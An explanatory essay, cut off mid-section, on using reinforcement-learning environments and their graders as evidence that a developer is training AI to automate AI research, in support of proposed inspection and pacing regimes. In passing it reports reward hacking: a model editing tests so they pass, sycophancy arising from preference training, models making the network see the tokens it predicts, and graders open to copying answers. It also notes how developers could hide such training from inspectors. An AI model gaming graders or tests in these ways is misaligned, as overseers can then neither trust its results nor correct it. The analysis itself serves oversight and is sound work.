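# Reinforcement learning environments as evidence that a developer is training AI to do AI research

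## Why inspectors would look at reinforcement learning rather than pretraining

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of general text and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Someone has to choose the RL tasks, and their choice may show which abilities the developer wants. One of these could be AI research capability, which is the ability to do the work that improves AI systems, including writing training code, running experiments, and choosing and judging research ideas.

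Suppose two developers are each in the middle of a large training run. One says openly that it wants an automated AI researcher. The other says it is building a coding product, and an inspector has to judge whether it is also building an automated researcher. The inspector can't tell from the data centres, since both projects need the same kinds of chips and a great deal of power. Testing the finished model helps more, but by then the training is over, and a strong coding model may be able to do some AI research whether or not anyone intended it. The inspector therefore has to look at what the developer puts into the training.

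### Who would send an inspector

International inspection of training runs remains a proposal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance they detect. One project they consider destabilising is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development autonomously.

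Such a threat keeps the peace only if states can tell a destabilising project from ordinary use of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and others, proposes that states draw that line, site data centres in remote places, and use AI systems to inspect the code and commands that run there. A short version of the argument, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, lists physical inspections of data centres, round-the-clock monitoring with tamper-evident cameras, and detailed records of who owns which chips. Cameras and chip records can show that a declared data centre holds the declared hardware. Only inspecting code and commands could help show what a run is for, and the inspection proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* do not single out RL tasks.

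AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a reply to the proposal, objects that the idea of mutual observation needs more work and could otherwise destabilize the scheme. In the case of the two developers above, a state could mistake the coding product for an automated researcher and sabotage something harmless, or make the opposite mistake and fail to stop the dangerous project.

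On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers asked for related tools in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported the higher figure a day later. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the ability to brake if they need it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and the letter does not call for a pause.

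*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the letter assumes that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that an option to slow the process is a good way to handle them. If that is right, a monitor has to track AI research capability in particular, rather than general measures such as the size of a training run.

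In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, gave AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as his first concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they could help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he adds that these evaluators could check whether a company follows the training practices it claims to follow. The inspector's job is similar, but an evaluator needs a claim to compare with practice, and a company may have said nothing about its RL tasks.

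Pacing proposals differ in what they would restrict. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the September essay as leaving room for limits on computing power, on the nature and structure of training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

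Some developers are open about wanting AI to do AI research, so inspectors don't need to infer it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which a system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. RL tasks matter as evidence when a developer denies such an aim, doesn't disclose it, or has promised to stay within a limit.

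### How the two stages work

In pretraining, the model reads text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The training process adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this across the corpus, which is the text and code the developer has gathered. The goal is always to predict the next piece of text, whether the document is a recipe or a paper on neural networks, so nobody writes a separate goal for each document.

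Reinforcement learning needs more apparatus than pretraining. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training environments, give the simple example of a repository (a software project's folder of files) with a failing test. A test is a short program that checks whether other code does what it should.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
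| Environment | The software setting in which the model acts: the files, tools and programs it can use, and how they respond | The repository, an operating system, and tools for editing files and running code |
| Task | One assignment inside an environment: an instruction together with a way of scoring the result | "Fix the bug", plus the tests that the repaired code must pass |
| Grader | The program or model that scores an attempt | A script that runs the tests and checks that they pass |
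| Rollout | One complete attempt; its written record is a transcript | The model reads the files, edits some code and declares itself finished |
| Environment mix | The whole set of environments in a training run, with the share of training each receives | This repository, thousands of others, and perhaps mathematics problems and simulated office software |

People in the industry use the word "environment" more loosely than it is used in the table. Some mean a single container with one task, and others mean a large collection of such containers.

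A model learns little from a single rollout. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) explains the process through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The model attempts the same task several times, from a handful up to hundreds. The grader scores each attempt, and the update makes the behaviour in the better attempts more probable. In its original form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the model tries to repair the repository 64 times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, each success gets a weight of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.2. The training therefore strongly reinforces whatever the two successful attempts did.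 If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

Developers have to keep updating their RL tasks as the model improves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task when the model passes it about 70% of the time. The tasks in use at a given time are therefore near the limit of what the model can do, and they show an inspector roughly which abilities the developer is then trying to improve.

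### The argument for RL as evidence

An inspector can learn little from pretraining because its goal is the same for every developer. People who make this argument usually add that leading developers' corpora are much alike, since every developer wants as much good text and code as it can get. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot easily check it because developers keep the contents of their corpora largely secret. The argument does not depend on this similarity. A broad corpus contains some of nearly everything, including machine-learning papers and training code, so finding them there is almost no evidence of what the developer intends.

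An RL task is a more deliberate thing. A developer selected it and either built it or bought it, commonly for $200 to $2,000 according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. The developer also had to settle, in a form that a computer can apply, what counts as doing well. Patel and AJ describe an unusually clear case from outside language models. Google trained a system called AlphaChip to lay out computer chips, with a reward that had three parts:

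reward = −(wirelength + α × congestion + γ × density)

The engineers experimented at length before choosing the weights α and γ to reflect the trade-offs they wanted. They decided that wirelength mattered most. Anyone who read the formula and its weights would learn what they valued and roughly how much.

The same reasoning applies to AI research. Prime Intellect, a company with a public hub of environments, has offered bounties for tasks that include the nanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to train a small language model as fast as possible. This is a research environment, meaning one whose tasks reward improving, training or studying an AI model. A grader that rewards shorter training time is stronger evidence than a folder of machine-learning papers, because someone decided that the model should get better at speeding up training.

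Developers may also regard their tasks as revealing. Barber and Denain report that one reason for building environments in-house is to keep "training priorities confidential". This is only modest evidence, because it comes from interviews about a market and the developers may have been thinking of rivals and product plans. Another reason on the same list is that developers have direct expertise in some domains "like AI research". If they build AI research environments in-house for that reason, the tasks an inspector would most like to see are among those least likely to pass through an outside supplier.

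The distinction between stages is imperfect, because developers reuse transcripts of successful rollouts as training examples in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and RL. An inspector who asked only for the list of RL tasks could miss a research environment whose transcripts were used in midtraining. It makes more sense to treat the tasks as the evidence, whichever stage of training the developer uses them in.

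### What is rewarded and why

A developer's choice of task shows what it rewards, but not its reason for doing so. A company might train its model to speed up other models' training because it wants an automated researcher, or because machine-learning engineers buy a lot of coding assistants. The grader would be the same in both cases.

Developers may also choose a task because it is easy to score, which has little to do with what they want the model to be used for. Mathematics and coding came first in RL for language models, and a program can check answers in both. Mathematics problems often need only an answer to compare, with no environment. Their use in training did not show that developers mainly wanted automated mathematicians. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers favour what is "valuable and what is quantifiable". AI research also has results that are easy to measure,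 such as training time, and a developer might choose AI research tasks for that reason alone.

Graders can also reward something other than what their designers wanted. Patel and AJ note that heavy use of unit tests teaches models to pass tests, when the engineers wanted good code. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests so that they would pass. Patel and AJ also attribute the flattery that OpenAI's GPT-4o became known for partly to RL on user preferences, which nobody designed to produce it. So an inspector should read a grader as an attempt, perhaps a poor one, to write down a goal. A reward for faster training runs is evidence that the developer wanted something in that area, but only tests of the model can show whether it learned to do research.

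Even finding an environment on a developer's servers would be ambiguous evidence of training, because developers also use environments to measure models. An employee of one environment start-up estimated that it gets 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarking, so an environment picked at random is more likely to be for training. That inference is weaker for research environments, because a cautious developer has good reason to measure AI research capability that it does not want to increase.

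### When an environment would be a signature

What the inspector needs is a signature: a feature of a training run that is much more likely if the developer pursues a given capability than if it does not. The definition compares two probabilities, and their ratio shows how much the feature should move the inspector's opinion:

P(feature, if the developer pursues AI research capability) ÷ P(feature, if it does not)

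A task that involves fixing a failing test in a repository is almost no evidence that a developer is pursuing an automated researcher. Nearly every developer of an automated researcher would train on such tasks, because research involves a lot of debugging, but so would nearly every developer of a coding product. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Machine-learning papers in the pretraining corpus are weak evidence for the same reason. A task that rewards finding a better way to pretrain language models is stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of developers pursuing an automated researcher would use it and 10% of other developers would. The ratio would be 8, so finding the task would multiply the odds that the developer is pursuing an automated researcher by 8.

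Both numbers could be wrong. The higher one falls if a model can learn research skills from ordinary coding tasks, because a developer could then leave out the research environments. This kind of transfer, where training on one sort of task improves performance on another, does happen in RL. Patel and AJ mention that OpenAI's o3 could work out where someone had taken a photograph, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. The lower number rises if commercial products need the same research tasks. A developer that wants to hide its purpose can also reduce the ratio by dropping the most revealing tasks or finding a product that would justify them.

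The most useful evidence may well be the overall mix of training tasks. Alibaba trained its Qwen-3 model with RL in more than 20 domains, and Patel and AJ expect developers to reach hundreds, so an inspector who searches a large run for one suspicious task will probably find one. A few tasks about speeding up model training, among thousands of ordinary repositories, would be consistent with a coding company that has some machine-learning customers. If those tasks made up a third of the training, they would be much harder to explain.

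## What an environment for training AI research contains

An inspector has to recognise a research environment before judging how much of an environment mix goes to AI research. Such an environment is a folder containing an instruction, some data, a program to improve, and a script that scores the result. The folders used to train a coding product look much the same and differ mainly in what the script measures.

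### The parts of a research task

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, describe a research task with four symbols:

T = (q, d, C, V)

Their system generates such tasks automatically. One of them uses HotpotQA, a public dataset of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the HotpotQA task |
|---|---|---|
| q | The instruction: a plain-language description of a machine-learning problem | Build a system that answers each question and picks out the sentences supporting the answer |
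| d | The dataset descriptor: which data to use, and its format | HotpotQA, with ten candidate paragraphs for each question |
| C | The starter code, including a weak but working solution (the baseline) | A script that answers "yes" to questions opening with words like "is" or "did", and otherwise gives the title of the first paragraph |
| V | The evaluation procedure, which turns any submission into a single number | A script that compares the submitted answers and sentences with the correct ones |

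V is the task's grader. Here it computes a joint F1 score, from 0 to 1, that measures overlap with both the correct answers and the correct supporting sentences. The baseline scores 0.022. Cai and colleagues wanted to leave that much room for improvement, and told the model that wrote the tasks to keep its baselines simple.

The four symbols leave out the tools and the limits. The agent, meaning the model plus the software that lets it act, works in a sandbox, which is a computer environment closed off from other systems. It can read and edit files, run commands and submit solutions for at most H rounds. It may submit more than once, and its best score counts:

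s* = the highest V(submission) in the rollout

A configuration file sets the time limit and makes the evaluation script read-only, so that the agent can't edit the code that grades it. The HotpotQA task allows five hours of training, and its description assumes one NVIDIA RTX A6000 (a workstation GPU) and eight processor cores.

The grader can still be cheated. The baseline loads its questions from HotpotQA's public validation data, and the same records contain the correct answers. An agent could copy them into its submission and score perfectly without training anything.

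An inspector needs the grader, because the same files can serve very different purposes. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, note that one environment can support any number of tasks, each with its own reward. If a developer kept the HotpotQA folder but replaced V with a test of whether the script runs without crashing, the result would be a bug-fixing task that happens to involve machine-learning code.

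### From 1,000 topics to 17,000 transcripts

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, did nearly all the work of building the tasks for Cai and colleagues. It proposed 1,000 machine-learning topics, wrote a description for each, and looked for matching data on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets. It found no valid dataset for 86 topics, which left 914. GPT-5 then wrote the starter code and the grader, and tried the task once. If the attempt crashed or produced no finite score, GPT-5 repaired the code or started over, up to a fixed number of tries. This produced 555 working environments, from 60.7% of the 914 topics.

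This check tested only whether each task ran from start to finish, so the tasks vary a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times. It consistently beat the baseline on 175 tasks, sometimes beat it on 185, submitted valid solutions that never beat it on 123, and produced no valid solution on 72.

The researchers then collected transcripts on a computing cluster, giving each running rollout its own GPU. They aimed for 256 rollouts per task, but time-outs and other faults cut the total to about 34,000, an average of 61 per task. After they removed weak attempts and transcripts longer than 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 17,000 remained.

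Cai and colleagues trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to imitate GPT-5's transcripts by predicting its reasoning and actions step by step. They did not use RL, and used the grader's scores only to help decide which transcripts to keep. They call RL on these environments "a natural next step", and a developer could do this with the same 555 folders.

The researchers tested the trained models on three benchmarks. MLGym has 13 tasks, ranging from image classification to simple games, and its AUP score summarizes the quality of an agent's submissions. MLAgentBench has design and debugging tasks with different code and graders. The figures are averages over three evaluation runs.

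| Model | MLGym AUP, before and after | MLAgentBench score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.911 → 0.963 (+5.7%) | 0.000 → 0.101 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.892 → 0.973 (+9.1%) | 0.044 → 0.215 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.929 → 0.984 (+5.9%) | 0.126 → 0.420 |

In the third benchmark, AutoResearch, the agent edits the training script of a small language model to make the model better at predicting unseen text. The trained agents improved the prediction score by 5% over the baselines, mainly by choosing better hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

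These gains are evidence that such environments teach something, but they are less solid than the averages suggest. On MLAgentBench, the trained 8B model scored 0.425, 0.219 and 0.000 in its three runs. Much of the improvement on MLGym came from producing a valid submission at all, which the untrained model often failed to do. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, the published averages imply that the trained 8B and 14B models each reached 100% accuracy in two of three runs. Honest training of an image classifier does not normally produce perfect accuracy. Copying the test labels would explain it, though the averages cannot show that this happened. The study also compares trained models only with untrained ones, so it does not show whether training on ordinary coding tasks would have helped as much.

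An openly available model can replace GPT-5 as the teacher. With transcripts from Qwen3-32B, the MLGym gains were 3.0% for the 8B model and 3.2% for the 14B, though GPT-5 had still built the tasks.

The number of rollouts allows a rough estimate of the computing involved. Assume that each rollout held its GPU for one hour:

34,000 rollouts × 1 GPU × 1 hour = 34,000 GPU-hours

That is nearly four years on a single GPU, or 34 hours on a cluster of 1,000. The one-hour figure is an assumption and could easily be wrong. GPT-5 was instructed to produce tasks that run in under 30 minutes, which would halve the total, while the HotpotQA task allows five hours, which would raise it to 170,000 GPU-hours. The estimate also omits failed rollouts and the computing that GPT-5 itself used. Even the high figure is only about a week on 1,000 GPUs, so a developer with a large data centre could produce a dataset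 like this without visibly changing its total chip use.

### Training a small language model faster

The best-documented research task for language models is the nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition. Competitors write a program that trains a model with 124 million parameters (weights) until its cross-entropy loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Cross-entropy loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. At a loss of 3.28, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27).

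Under the standard rules, the program runs on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Early entries took 45 minutes. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of the same name lowered the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 in February, the third contribution to the record by an AI system. The speedrun also produced Muon, an optimiser (the algorithm that determines how to adjust the weights), which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI later used to train its large model Kimi K2.

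At least one research group has used RL to train a model on the speedrun. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm. Each rollout starts from an existing speedrun program. Qwen3.5-4B diagnoses a weakness, proposes one change and names the risks. A stronger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, then writes the code. The new program runs on eight A100 GPUs, an older type than the H100, and the sandbox stops it after 1,500 seconds.

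Their simpler grader, which they used for comparison, works as follows, where t is the running time in seconds and L is the final loss:

- If the program reaches the target: reward = −t + 20,000 × (3.28 − L)
- If it runs but misses the target: reward = −1,500 − 20,000 × (L − 3.28)
- If it crashes or breaks the rules: reward = −3,000

The grader counts at most 0.03 of the difference in loss. For example, a hypothetical program that finishes in 600 seconds with a loss of 3.275 gets −600 + 100 = −500. One that ends at 3.29 gets −1,500 − 200 = −1,700, however quickly it ran. As in AlphaChip's reward, the weights show the trade-off, with each 0.001 reduction in loss worth 20 seconds.

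Tian and Yang's method penalizes the model for the time it uses, at a rate that changes with how much reward per second its best earlier attempts earned. They report that, with the same time budget, the loss fell below the target by a margin 85.7% larger with this method than with the simpler grader.

In their instruction to the model, the researchers say that changing a hyperparameter alone is a wasted attempt, and they ask for a new mechanism, such as a different attention structure (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) or a change to the optimiser. The reward formula includes none of this, so an inspector who read only the formula would learn that the researchers wanted faster training, but not that they wanted new ideas for achieving it.

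This RL requires a lot of compute. One full-length attempt uses 8 GPUs for 1,500 seconds, or 3.3 GPU-hours, and the model's weights change only after a batch of 64 attempts. Running the proposed programs alone can therefore take up to 213 GPU-hours per update. At that rate, the 34,000 GPU-hours assumed above would be enough for about 160 updates.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the speedrun easier to manage. They fixed the training time at 25 minutes, so every attempt takes about the same time, and used 1 ÷ loss as the reward. During development, models several times altered the attention mechanism so that the network could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The final grader prevents this by making the network predict one token at a time.

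### Writing faster GPU code

Programs for GPUs consist largely of kernels, small routines that carry out one calculation across thousands of parallel units. A faster kernel reduces training time without changing what the model learns. Writing faster kernels is one of the main ways to save time in the speedrun. *Aster*'s record came from refining kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU code, so that they moved data more efficiently and avoided repeated work. In one edit that Tian and Yang show, their agent likewise rewrote part of the Muon optimiser as a Triton kernel.

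In both cases the grade is the speedrun's time, which doesn't show whether a speedup came from a better kernel or a better training method. The nanoGPT environment in *Progress over Points* (2025) gives the agent more information. It reports the validation loss, the training time, and the fifteen most time-consuming kernels, with the number of times the program called each.

A task that only involves speeding up kernels would not have to include training a model. Its grader could check that the new kernel matches the old one's outputs within a small tolerance, then time both. Such a task would be weaker evidence of interest in AI research than a speedrun, because companies that only run finished models also want fast kernels, as do scientists who run large simulations.

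### Replicating a paper

Replication tasks ask an agent to reproduce a known result, usually from a written description. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 such tasks, taken from the history of the nanoGPT speedrun. In each, the agent gets the training script of one record and has to reproduce the improvement behind the next. It may also get a hint, which ranges from pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) to a description like one in a research paper. A grader can grade the agent's program by timing it against the record it was meant to match.

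The models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Aster's entry shows, however, that by early 2026 an AI system could improve on the current record as well as try to match past ones. The benchmark was designed to measure models, but its 19 tasks have everything needed for RL.

Few papers can be reduced to one number as easily as a speedrun record. For replication in general, Cai and colleagues point to PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark of whether AI can replicate AI research. When a paper has many claims and experiments, someone has to decide which of them count as replicated and how much each is worth. A grader based on those decisions would reveal more about its designer's idea of good research than one that only measures time, but it would also be harder to build and easier for a model to fool.

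### Post-training a model

The second environment that Si and colleagues built is for post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including RL. The agent starts with a working version of GRPO, the RL algorithm described earlier, and has to find a better algorithm. The agent's algorithm trains a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters for a fixed time, and the score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers keep the scoring code in a separate file that the agent cannot change.

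An agent that does well at this task has improved, at a tiny scale, the method developers use to train models like itself. Of the examples here, this task is the closest to the self-improvement that worries the people who propose inspections.

Si and colleagues first ran an evolutionary search in both of their environments. In this search, a model proposes ideas, receives their results, and builds on the best ones, while its weights stay the same. On the post-training task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. On the speedrun, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry took 2.1 minutes.

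The researchers then trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters using RL, with the same scores as rewards. Its average idea improved, but its best idea did not. The model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out, and its reasoning became shorter. This is a poor outcome for research, where one excellent idea is worth more than many decent ones. The result comes from a single mid-sized model and may not hold for a frontier developer with better methods.

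The search used the environments to do research directly, without training the model that came up with the ideas. A developer that runs thousands of attempts at a post-training task might therefore be training an AI researcher, measuring one, or already using one to do research. To tell whether it is training one, an inspector would have to check whether the developer uses the scores to update the model's weights.

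### Making research tasks cheap enough for RL

RL needs many attempts at every task, and research tasks are slow to score. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, put the contrast in numbers. The unit tests in a software task run in seconds, while one execution of the code in a typical machine-learning task takes nearly 200 seconds. The cost of training on one task grows with

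N × T × c

where N is the number of rollouts, T is the number of steps in each, and c is the time to run the code once. With 8 rollouts of 20 steps (numbers chosen for illustration), a c of 200 seconds comes to almost nine hours of execution for a single task.

Zhou and colleagues at Meta found that most of this time depends on the size of the dataset. They therefore had language models invent new tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each. One model takes the structure of an existing task, such as classifying photographs of animals, and applies it to another subject, such as damage to roads. Another writes a program that generates the images and labels them by a hidden rule. The average execution then takes less than 15 seconds, and the nine hours in the example fall to 40 minutes.

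The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on these tasks with GRPO. On a benchmark made from competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website, the models won medals 20.3% to 66.9% more often, in relative terms, than versions trained by imitation. In this case, RL on small, artificial tasks improved performance on real ones. Datasets this small can teach a model the routine of machine-learning work (preparing data, choosing a method, reading the results and trying again), but they can teach it little about what happens in a large training run.

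Tian and Yang also trained on 22 Kaggle tasks, most with a ten-minute limit, and gave each attempt two ordinary processor cores and no GPU. On a task to identify who wrote horror stories, their agent learned to use logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in five seconds and beat a slower program from the comparison model. Because the grader lowered scores for time used, a program that crashed on its first line would have lost almost nothing and could have outscored honest attempts. They therefore scored every failure as if it had used the full time limit and subtracted a further 10. An earlier project, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), had to correct for a related problem, in which fast solutions came back first and had too much influence on the training.

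These Kaggle tasks are research environments by the definition used so far, since they reward training a model. But the model may be a classifier for horror stories that trains in five seconds, and data analysts in banks and shops do similar work every day. A task to improve a language model's optimiser is much stronger evidence of a developer's interest in AI research.

### Research, bug-fixing and office tasks side by side

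Some published RL projects are useful comparisons. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) trains Qwen 3.5 models with GRPO on command-line tasks, and tests supplied with each task determine the reward. This is close to the example of the repository with a failing test. Office software resembles the setting of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026), where the agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools, and a program checks its work. Web-search agents are also similar, and *OffSeeker* (2026) gives them ten minutes per task. The entries for office software marked "inferred" are based on these similar cases.

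| Feature | Research environment | Bug-fixing environment | Office-software environment | Specific to AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs inside the sandbox | One per rollout for Cai and colleagues; eight for Tian and Yang's speedrun; none for their Kaggle tasks | Usually none | Usually none (inferred) | Partly: a useful hint when present, but its absence proves little |
| Length of a rollout | From under a minute for a tiny dataset to several hours | Often minutes; each run of the tests takes seconds | Minutes (inferred) | No: difficult tasks of any kind can take hours |
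| What the grader measures | The loss, accuracy or training time of a model | Whether the tests pass | Whether the agent made the right changes and tool calls | Yes, especially if the model is a language model |
| Whose code the agent edits | The code that trains another model | An application or software library | Usually nobody's: the agent changes records and documents | Mostly, though machine-learning products also contain training code |
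| Tools | Command line, file editor, a way to submit | Command line, file editor | The application's own functions, messages to a user | No: research and bug-fixing share them |

The grader is the strongest evidence of the features, but examining it takes the most access. GPUs in a sandbox might show up in a cluster's scheduling records, but an inspector can learn what a grader measures only by reading its code. The features are also stronger evidence together than separately. A bug-fixing task in a machine-learning library edits training code but has an ordinary pass-or-fail grader, and a kernel task may need a GPU without training anything. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a task in which the agent edits a language model's training code, runs it on several GPUs, and is rewarded based on the resulting loss. One possible explanation is that the developer is building a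 product for machine-learning engineers.

An inspector who looks only inside the sandbox could miss that the model is practising AI research. In the system that Si and colleagues built, the model in training writes its ideas in plain language. A different model turns them into code on a machine without GPUs, a scheduler sends the code to a separate cluster, and the results come back as numbers. Tian and Yang divide the work in a similar way. The training transcripts contain a few paragraphs of advice about a program, followed by a score, and the GPU jobs that produced the score look like any other small experiments on the developer's cluster. The inspector would have to trace the score back to those jobs to see what the model was being trained to do.

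## Whether skills learned in other environments carry over to AI research

An inspector might trace every score in a training run and find no task that rewards improving an AI model. Whether this is reassuring depends on how well skills from other tasks transfer to AI research. If RL on ordinary coding tasks is enough to produce a capable AI researcher, a developer loses little by leaving out research environments, so their absence doesn't show that it isn't building an automated researcher. If models can learn research only from research tasks, a developer that has none probably isn't building one.

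Let *a* be the share of developers pursuing AI research capability that would use research environments, and *b* the share of other developers that would. Finding such an environment multiplies the odds that a developer is pursuing the capability by the likelihood ratio, *a* ÷ *b*. Searching the whole run and finding none multiplies the odds by (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*). In the table, *b* stays at 10%, as in the earlier example, and only *a* changes. All the percentages are invented.

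| How far coding skills transfer | a | Odds if the inspector finds a research environment | Odds if the inspector finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks alone are enough | 20% | × 2 | × 0.89 |
| Coding tasks teach part of the job | 80% | × 8 | × 0.22 |
| Only research tasks teach research | 100% | × 10 | × 0 |

In every row of the table, finding a research environment is evidence that the developer is training AI to do AI research, but the evidence is much weaker in the top row, where skills carry over most. An inspector who finds none learns almost nothing in that row. In the bottom row, where skills carry over least, the inspector can conclude that the developer is not doing this training.

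If coding skills transferred strongly to AI research, a company that only wanted a coding product would also end up with an automated researcher. An inspector could correctly identify the company's purpose and still miss the danger.

Skills learned in other environments may carry over to some parts of AI research more than others. Research takes engineering, which includes writing code, debugging it and running experiments, and judgement, which includes deciding which idea to try and what a result means. Coding tasks give a model constant practice at engineering, but they usually state the goal in advance, so they offer less practice at judgement. The two overlap, since noticing that an experiment has gone wrong takes some of both.

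### From coding tasks to machine-learning tasks

A direct test of transfer would start with one model and make two copies. Researchers would give both copies the same amount of RL, one on ordinary repositories and the other on research tasks. They would then test both copies and the original on research tasks that neither copy had seen. The fraction of the benefit that coding alone provides would be

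(score after coding RL − original score) ÷ (score after research RL − original score)

A fraction near 1 would match the top row of the table, and a fraction near 0 would match the bottom row. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses a related design for agents in general, training in one environment at a time and testing in the others. Nobody seems to have published the version an inspector would need, with training in software engineering and testing in machine-learning research.

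The closest evidence comes from Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter coding model from Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks. The model had to change an existing repository in 1,000 of them and produce a specified result from the command line in the other 700.

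The grader gives partial credit, so a rollout that passes 3 of 12 checks on the requested feature scores 0.25. For repository tasks, the score falls to zero if the model breaks anything that worked before, even if all 12 new checks pass. Partial credit keeps hard tasks useful when every attempt in a group fails, which happens in 43% of groups of eight if the model has a 10% chance of solving the task (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

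After training, the model improved on all six benchmarks the researchers tried. They had collected the training tasks before four of these benchmarks came out.

| Benchmark | What the tasks involve | Number of tasks | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in existing repositories | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding large new features | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
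| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work, including data science | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder work in seven fields, one of them machine learning | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over many hours, including some machine-learning engineering | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

On the benchmarks that include machine learning, the model gained only a few tasks, going from 0 to 5 of 66 on Terminal-Bench 4 and from 1 to 5 of 20 on SWE-Marathon. The SWE-Marathon gain could be due to chance (p = 0.089), but the improvement across all the benchmarks together is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001).

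Mehta and colleagues do not report the machine-learning tasks separately, so the newly solved tasks might all come from other fields. They did not have the A100 GPU that one SWE-Marathon task needed, and counted that task as a failure for both versions of the model. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result, since it built the training tasks.

Mehta and colleagues compared transcripts from before and after training and found that the original model had often nearly succeeded. On DeepSWE, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model built almost all of what was asked, but it put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. The researchers conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that RL taught it to finish the work.

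Some of these habits would also help a researcher. One task asked for a program to solve a two-dimensional equation and supplied no reference answer. The original model treated the problem as one-dimensional and checked its program against data generated under the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that would produce it, and used the pair as an independent check. The check exposed an error before the model submitted its program. None of the training tasks involved equations of this kind.

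Working out what would count as evidence is part of research judgement, so coding tasks may teach a little of that judgement. The example is only suggestive. The researchers picked it from tasks that the trained model solved and the original did not, so it doesn't show how often the habit appears.

### From office work to software

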